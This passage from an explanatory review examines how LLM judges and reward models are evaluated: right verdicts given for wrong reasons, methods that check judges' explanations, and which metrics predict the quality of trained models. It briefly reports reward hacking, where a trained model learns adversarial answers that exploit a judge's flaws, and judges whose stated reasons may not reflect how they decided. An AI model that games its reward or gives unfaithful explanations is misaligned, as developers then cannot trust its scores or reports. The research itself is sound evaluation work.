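| Qwen3-14B, outcome reward | 51.0% | 40.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained as a judge | 48.2% | 44.5% |
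| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 52.6% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 73.7% |

When $F$ is below the formula score, some of the mismatches can't be guesses. The judge may have followed a shortcut, such as formatting. It may have had a valid reason that the reference leaves out, which is likely when one answer is better in several ways. Or its explanation may not describe how it reached the verdict. A developer would want to remove shortcuts, keep valid reasons and investigate inaccurate explanations, but all three lower $F$ equally.

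Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, had fewer mismatched reasons than the know-or-guess assumption predicts. It was wrong on about 22 of 100 pairs, so about 22 of its correct verdicts should have been lucky, but only about four had mismatched reasons. Either it wrote good explanations for its guesses, or most of its errors weren't failed guesses. The second is quite plausible on preference data, since a judge can have a reasoned preference that the annotators didn't share.

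The table also shows that a score corrected for chance still gives credit for shortcuts. A judge that always picks the longer answer and is right on 65% of pairs has a corrected score of 30%, because the formula subtracts only the accuracy expected from coin flips. The more often the longer answer matches the label, the higher the corrected score. Checking the judge's reasons could reject all of its correct verdicts, provided the judge states that it chose by length.

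### Who wrote the reference?

In the R-Align benchmark, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference rationales, compared the judges' explanations with them, and was itself one of the judges. It had the lowest spurious correctness on all three datasets, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3, 1.7% on RewardBench 2 and 1.6% on PPE-Preference.

For HelpSteer3, Gemini merged the comments of three human annotators into one reference explanation. The other two datasets contain only labels, so the researchers told Gemini which answer had won and asked it to write a reference explaining why. A judge could likewise pick an answer at random and then justify it. It could pass the check whenever the pick was right, as long as it argued the way Gemini does. On PPE-Preference, Gemini disagreed with the human label on 37% of pairs. On the rest, its reasons nearly always matched the references, as expected given that it had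 written them.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a strict comparison could penalize valid alternative reasons. But they note that other strong models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also have low rates, and they think this suggests that good preference data has fairly objective reasons behind it. The rates may also be low because strong models explain things in similar ways.

The human validation covered the comparison step. Annotators looked at 53 HelpSteer3 pairs that Qwen3-14B had judged correctly and decided whether its explanation matched the reference. Gemini's F1 score against their decisions, which combines precision and recall, was 0.904. If about 60% of the explanations matched, in line with Qwen3-14B's overall rate, calling every one a match would score 0.75. So Gemini compared explanations fairly well, at least when another model had written them. But the annotators used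 the same references, so their agreement with Gemini doesn't show that the references were right or complete.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a second group (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' critiques on HelpSteer3 directly with those of the human annotators. They found flawed critiques behind 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, more than double the R-Align figure of 12.4% for the same model. The rate of spurious correctness evidently depends a lot on how researchers measure it, so comparisons between judges are safer than the absolute numbers.

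The same researchers argue that this problem is much worse for pairwise judging than for mathematics, where a model seldom reaches the right number by bad reasoning. A checker without a reference faces much the same difficulty as the judge it is checking, and the researchers also tested whether it needs one. Of 49 critiques that they had labelled as sound or unsound, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified about 36 correctly without a reference and about 45 when it compared the main points with a human critique. GPT-5 mini went from 24 to 42.

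Human critiques are expensive, so these researchers also trained a model to predict the comparison's result on pairs that have only a label. *EnGRICH* (2026) instead turns human critiques into reusable criteria for such pairs and reports gains on seven benchmarks.

### Matching a human checklist

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the single match-or-fail decision with a checklist. GPT-5 split the HelpSteer3 annotators' comments into separate, concrete reasons. Another model then matched the judge's reasons to them one to one, so a broad remark couldn't count twice.

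In one pair, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both correctly chose response B. But o3-mini's explanation cited B's emoji and B's statement that its ads were under 100 characters, and it matched none of the four human reasons. The larger o3's explanation cited A's failure to stay within the limit or name the product, and it matched three.

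The reward is the outcome reward (1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one) multiplied by average precision, a score that is higher when the matching reasons come early in the judge's list. Suppose the checklist has four reasons and the judge gives three, of which the first and third match. The precision is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so a correct verdict earns $(1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42$. If the two matches had come first, it would have earned 0.5.

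Compared with an outcome reward alone, this raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench. A language model trained with the new judge won 69.1% of creative writing comparisons on Arena-Hard v2, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the outcome-rewarded judge. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the gain from 19.1% to 21.2% was within the margins of error.

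Before training, the judge's reasons covered 25% of the human checklist. Training with the outcome reward lowered this to 21%, while the combined reward raised it to 37%. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% under the outcome reward and fell almost to zero under the combined reward. On creative writing pairs from different annotators, though, coverage under the combined reward rose only from 24% to 25%, so the judge may partly have learned what HelpSteer3 annotators tend to mention.

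### Checking reasons without a reference

*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces DECERT, a method that scores explanations without needing reference explanations. Each explanation gets three scores between 0 and 1. Soundness measures whether its claims are true of the two answers and follow from one another. Coverage measures how many of the important differences between the answers it mentions, using a list that another model writes without seeing the judgment. Decision support measures whether the verdict would still follow if every criterion the explanation leaves unsettled went against it. The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

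In one pair, the question is how many hours light takes to travel $7.15 \times 10^{12}$ meters. Response A gives 6.62 hours, which is right, and response B gives about five minutes. Two sampled judgments chose A. One identified B's conversion error and scored 0.98. The other, which called B's five minutes "factually correct" and preferred A mostly for its presentation, scored 0.49.

DECERT samples eight judgments for each pair of answers and uses the scores to build training pairs for DPO. If some verdicts are right and some wrong, it always ranks a right one above a wrong one. If all eight are right, it ranks the best-explained judgment above the worst-explained, provided their scores differ enough. About 3,000 of the 8,000 training pairs came from these all-correct sets. Adding such pairs to outcome-only training raised the share of RM-Bench pairs that Llama 3.1 8B judged correctly in both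 orders from 46.7% to 52.9%, though some of that gain could be due to the extra training data.

Compared with outcome-only training, the full method raised RM-Bench accuracy by 3.7 points for Llama and 2.7 points for Qwen3-8B. On JudgeBench, it raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders by 3.5 points for Llama and 3.7 points for Qwen3-8B, or about 12 and 13 of the 350 pairs. The training also made the judges less sensitive to the order of the responses, although it included no swapped pairs. On HelpSteer3, Llama judged 60.0% of pairs correctly in both orders, up from 45.2% before training. Sun, Bai and colleagues do not report using such a judge to train another model.

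To test the scores, the researchers damaged 2,000 explanations. Inventing evidence lowered soundness in 90.5% of cases, and reversing the verdict lowered decision support in 95.5%. Omissions were harder to detect, and even the combined score missed about a third of the cases where key points were deleted. It also wrongly marked down about a fifth of the explanations that were changed only by adding true but irrelevant details. The list of important differences is the weakest part, because the model that writes it had an F1 of only 0.29 against issues identified by people. DECERT can therefore catch a false reason more reliably than a trivial one, such as a length-counting judge's true observation that B is longer.

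### Imitating a judge that has read the explanation

Hong and colleagues train a judge to imitate a copy of itself that has read the annotator's explanation. Their method does not check whether a verdict was lucky. The judge receives corrections whether its own verdict was right or wrong, so a lucky guess earns no reward.

Many of those word-by-word corrections did not help. A 30-billion-parameter judge trained on all of them averaged 80.2% over two benchmarks, no better than the 80.3% for an outcome reward. Hong and colleagues then dropped the 70% of word positions where reading the explanation had made the copy most certain relative to the judge, and the average rose to 82.5%. The choice of positions mattered, since dropping a random 70% gave 79.6% and dropping the 70% where the copy was least certain relative to the judge gave 79.2%. The researchers suggest that training on the dropped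 positions makes the judge memorize one name for a criterion, such as "readability", while training on the others lets it keep considering several relevant criteria. Outcome training still did better on RewardBench 2's mathematics pairs, by 87.4% to 84.2%, perhaps because there is little doubt there about which criterion matters.

Hong and colleagues had each judge pick the best of eight creative responses in a knockout tournament, rather than using the judge to train a model. The outcome-trained judge's picks won 55.6% of the time against a fixed set of opponents, and the self-distilled judge's picks won 63.2%.

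### Did the reasons produce the verdict?

All of the checks examine a judge's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it decided. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) showed judges the same pairs of summaries with true labels, swapped labels or meaningless badges. Both the verdicts and the explanations shifted towards the labels. The judges were more stable when they had to write notes on each criterion, with quotations, and then score the summaries from those notes without revising the notes.

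Training can also make a judge's verdicts contradict its reasoning. This happened when Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded the judge only for matching the human checklist, and not for its verdicts.

Sun, Bai and colleagues tested whether a judge's explanations change when the answers do. They edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs so that an important point changed. Llama updated its assessment of that point in 64.5% of cases before training and 88.9% afterwards. But an explanation can describe the answers accurately without having determined the verdict, and the researchers say they haven't shown that the explanations reflect how the judge decides.

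R-Align's smaller judge raises the same doubt. Its spurious correctness fell by 11 points while its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose by only 0.2, so it may mainly have learned to write better explanations. But the model it trained, which received only the judge's verdicts without its reasons, scored 1.6 points higher than the one trained by the original judge, which is some evidence against that reading. If that gain is more than noise, learning to give better reasons must also have changed which answers the judge preferred, in a way that barely affected its HelpSteer3 accuracy.

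## Do corrected scores pick the judge that trains a better model?

The judges RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B had almost the same accuracy but opposite effects on the models they trained. Correcting accuracy for chance doesn't help a developer choose between judges, because it leaves them in the same order. Accuracy predicts fairly well which judge will pick good answers from a set, but much less well which will train a good model. Some measures that rank the judges differently have predicted training results better, though the studies are small.

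### The limit on rescaled scores

Suppose a developer trains one model with each of ten judges, then checks how well the judges' scores predicted the models' quality. Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the judges, so a correction that preserves that order gives the same correlation as raw accuracy. On balanced forced choices, the formula score and Cohen's kappa only rescale accuracy, so Pearson's correlation, which uses the sizes of the scores, also stays the same.

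Correction can, however, change the ranking of judges when a leaderboard averages tests with different chance levels. Suppose one judge scores 80% on a two-option test and 60% on a four-option test, while another scores 70% and 72%. The second judge has the higher raw average, 71% to 70%. After correction for chance, the first has the higher average, 53% to 51%. The correction doubles differences on the two-option test but multiplies those on the four-option test by only 4/3, so it gives the two-option test more weight. Correcting for guessing doesn't guarantee that the new weights will predict training results better.

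### Four options instead of two

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) changed the test rather than the score. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the judge must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers wanted a wider gap between strong judges' scores and chance, and more trustworthy scores on hard subjects, where judges may do little better than guess.

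Under the know-or-guess model, a judge that knows 40% of the answers scores 70% with two options and 55% with four. With four options, estimating that 40% to a given precision takes about half as many questions, though each question has twice as many answers to evaluate. Unlike a chance correction, extra options can also change how judges rank, because a judge that usually picks the right answer over one weak alternative may often pick the strongest of three alternatives instead.

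Malik and colleagues first tested whether the scores predict performance in best-of-N selection, in which a model writes several answers and a judge picks one. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks. Scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. The reward models ranged widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

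The researchers then used 17 reward models to train the language model Tulu 3 8B with PPO. Before this training, it averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to give worse results, but all those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 raised the average to about the same level, close to the 60.3 that DPO achieved. These results come from the best checkpoint for each reward model, which could hide differences in how long training remained stable.

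The correlation did not hold when the reward model came from a different model lineage than the model in training, or had learned from different prompts. In those cases, some top-scoring reward models failed to improve the model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) explains that benchmark accuracy can mislead because, during training, a reward model evaluates only the answers of the model being trained, which may differ greatly from the benchmark's. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), an accurate reward model may also train a model poorly if it gives nearly the same score to all of that model's answers.

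### Choosing among answers to one prompt

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, examined a judge that scores answers one at a time. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, gave scores from 0 to 100 to four answers for each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Across all the answers, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores. But choosing the answer it scored highest for each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved, a percentage Landesberg calls recovery.

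Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. GPT-5's scores partly distinguished prompts that had received good answers from those that hadn't, but this doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27. Including a deliberately bad answer for each prompt raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, so a benchmark with many easy comparisons can make a judge look much more useful than it is. In a pilot with 24 prompts, where all the candidates for a prompt came from one model, recovery was 2% despite an overall correlation of 0.70.

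Landesberg also tested rescaling by fitting a curve that converts each judge's scores into estimates of the reference scores. Across five judges, this raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but lowered recovery by 0.3 points. The curve only rises, so it can't move a lower-scoring answer ahead of a higher-scoring one. Adding the answer's length to the calculation raised recovery by 2.6 points because it broke ties, but it also made the judges' preferences less accurate.

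The five judges, tested on 500 prompts, show that an overall correlation can still be useful:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation puts the judges in the same order as recovery does, while the correlation within prompts swaps two of them. Five judges are too few to say which measure is the better guide. In this sample, the overall correlation correctly showed which judge to choose but gave a misleading idea of how much a judge would help.

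### Ties that hid knowledge

GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so about two thirds of the pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied. An evaluator might assume the judge couldn't tell tied answers apart and count each tie as a coin toss. To test this assumption, Landesberg showed 7,000 pairs to GPT-5 and asked which answer was better.

The 7,000 pairs included 3,662 that GPT-5 had scored equally although the reference scores differed. The new prompt still allowed a tie, but GPT-5 named a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, and its accuracy was 78.5%. Under know-or-guess, it knew the better answer for 57% of these pairs, which would otherwise have counted as coin tosses. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% where the reference scores were close to 94.1% where they were far apart, so some of the answers it had scored equally differed greatly in quality.

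A tie can thus result from a coarse scale as well as from ignorance, so treating every tie as ignorance discards knowledge. Dropping tied pairs from a training set would lose the same information. The utility test that Usami and colleagues used alongside their clone test guards against a similar loss.

Over all 7,000 pairs, direct comparison raised recovery from 21% to 61%. Both figures were higher because 500 of the pairs were easy ones with a deliberately bad answer. But direct comparison did worse than separate scores in a stricter best-of-four test, which compared every answer with every other and accounted for the number of tokens used. This was true both for GPT-4.1 mini and in a pilot with GPT-5.

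### Which measures predict training results?

Landesberg trained no models. The closest thing to a direct comparison of measures is an earlier experiment by Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, which introduced the PPE benchmarks. They used nine reward models to choose training pairs for nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B, trained the copies with DPO and entered them in Chatbot Arena, where people cast 12,190 votes.

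Among the measures based on human preferences, plain pairwise accuracy best predicted the trained models' Arena scores. Measures of the reward models' confidence did no better. Arena scores had almost no correlation with how closely each reward model's ranking of 20 existing chatbots matched the human ranking, and they correlated negatively with scores on the original RewardBench.

Frick and colleagues found that accuracy predicted best, with a correlation of 0.80, when they used each reward model's weakest categories of prompt instead of its average. They suggest that a model in training can exploit a weakness in any category. This measure can change the order of the judges, which a correction for chance cannot do. But the study had only nine reward models, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.96, and 0.80 was the highest correlation among the several ways of combining categories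 that the researchers tried. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also reports that the choice of test can improve prediction, with higher correlations than other benchmarks for both best-of-N selection and PPO.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, instead changed which errors count. Suppose a model's answers to a prompt earn an average reward of 5. If the reward model gives a good answer 2 and a bad one 3, it ranks them wrongly, but both are below average, so training generally makes both less likely. If it gives them 6 and 7, training favors the bad answer. Ordinary accuracy counts both mistakes, while "harm-aware" accuracy counts only the second. The researchers trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, three times each, and measured the improvement with a further reward model, not human raters. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted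 the improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

The highest correlations come from Lai and colleagues, whose measure requires a correct verdict with matching reasons. Its correlation with the trained models' scores was 0.92 on RewardBench 2 and 0.96 on PPE-Preference, compared with 0.38 and 0.22 for accuracy. These results cover the same few judges as the HelpSteer3 figures given earlier, including the one whose trained model collapsed, so they aren't independent confirmation.

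### More accurate judges, worse stories

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found cases where the more accurate judge trained the worse model. They trained two kinds of judge to compare short stories. One kind learned through GRPO to reason before its verdict, and the other learned from labelled examples to give only a verdict. (The GRPO reward included a bonus for being right in both orders, but it only rescaled the rewards within each group, so GRPO canceled it.)

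The reasoning judges were more accurate than the verdict-only judges at all five sizes tested. But when the judges trained story-writing models, the verdict-only judges produced the higher peak Elo rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. Their average lead over all eight was 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of head-to-head comparisons. An earlier checkpoint of one reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, also trained a better writer than a later checkpoint with 82.3%.

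The judge that rated the stories was also verdict-only, and it had supplied the training labels for all the other judges, so the verdict-only ones may have shared its quirks. When a different, larger model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the writers trained by verdict-only judges in only 42. High ratings also didn't ensure variety. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best-rated writer trained by the verdict-only judge opened with the same line.

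*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the opposite result. Training with a judge that didn't reason led to severe reward hacking, in which a model exploits the judge's flaws instead of improving. A model trained with a reasoning judge scored well with a separate AI evaluator, but its high score on Arena-Hard v2 came from learning to write adversarial answers. Both studies used AI evaluators, so it's hard to know which kind of judge would train the model that people prefer.

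### Does calibration help?

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) points out that benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 leave out calibration. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) ranked RewardBench 2's reward models by calibration error, the average gap between their confidence and their accuracy. This ranking only partly matched the leaderboard, so taking calibration into account could change which judge a developer chooses.

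Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested whether better calibration leads to a better trained model. They built two judges on the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. One took its confidence from the probabilities of the next word, and the other from an additional trained component. Both judges estimated the probability that a single answer to a mathematics problem was correct, and the researchers calibrated both with the same labels. They then used each judge's estimates as the reward for Qwen3 1.7B:

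| Reward | Calibration error during training | Accuracy on MATH500 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 72.2% |
| Random | – | 72.8% |
| Next-word judge | 0.141 | 75.5% |
| Judge with the trained component | 0.074 | 76.8% |
| Answer key | – | 76.9% |

Halving the calibration error was associated with a gain of 1.3 points, but the 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 3.1, and each reward was used in only one training run. The better-calibrated judge also ranked correct answers above wrong ones more often, so even a real gain might not be due to calibration. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the trained component.

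### Untested predictors

No published study appears to have tested whether kappa, accuracy in both orders or item response ability predicts the quality of a trained model better than raw accuracy does. Kappa can't do better on balanced forced choices, because it ranks judges in the same order as accuracy. Item response ability has little room to do better when every judge sees the same pairs, since its correlation with accuracy on JudgeBench was 0.995.

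Scoring judges by accuracy in both orders can change their ranking, but the new ranking is not always better. Suppose that one judge is right in both orders on 62 of 100 pairs, wrong in both on 18 and split on 20, while another is right in both on 68, wrong in both on 28 and split on 4. The second judge has the higher accuracy in both orders, 68% to 62%, but the first has the higher ordinary accuracy, 72% to 70%. If the developer discards split pairs, as Raychev and colleagues did, the second judge would supply more labels, 96 to 80, but only 71% of them would be right, compared with 78% of the first's.
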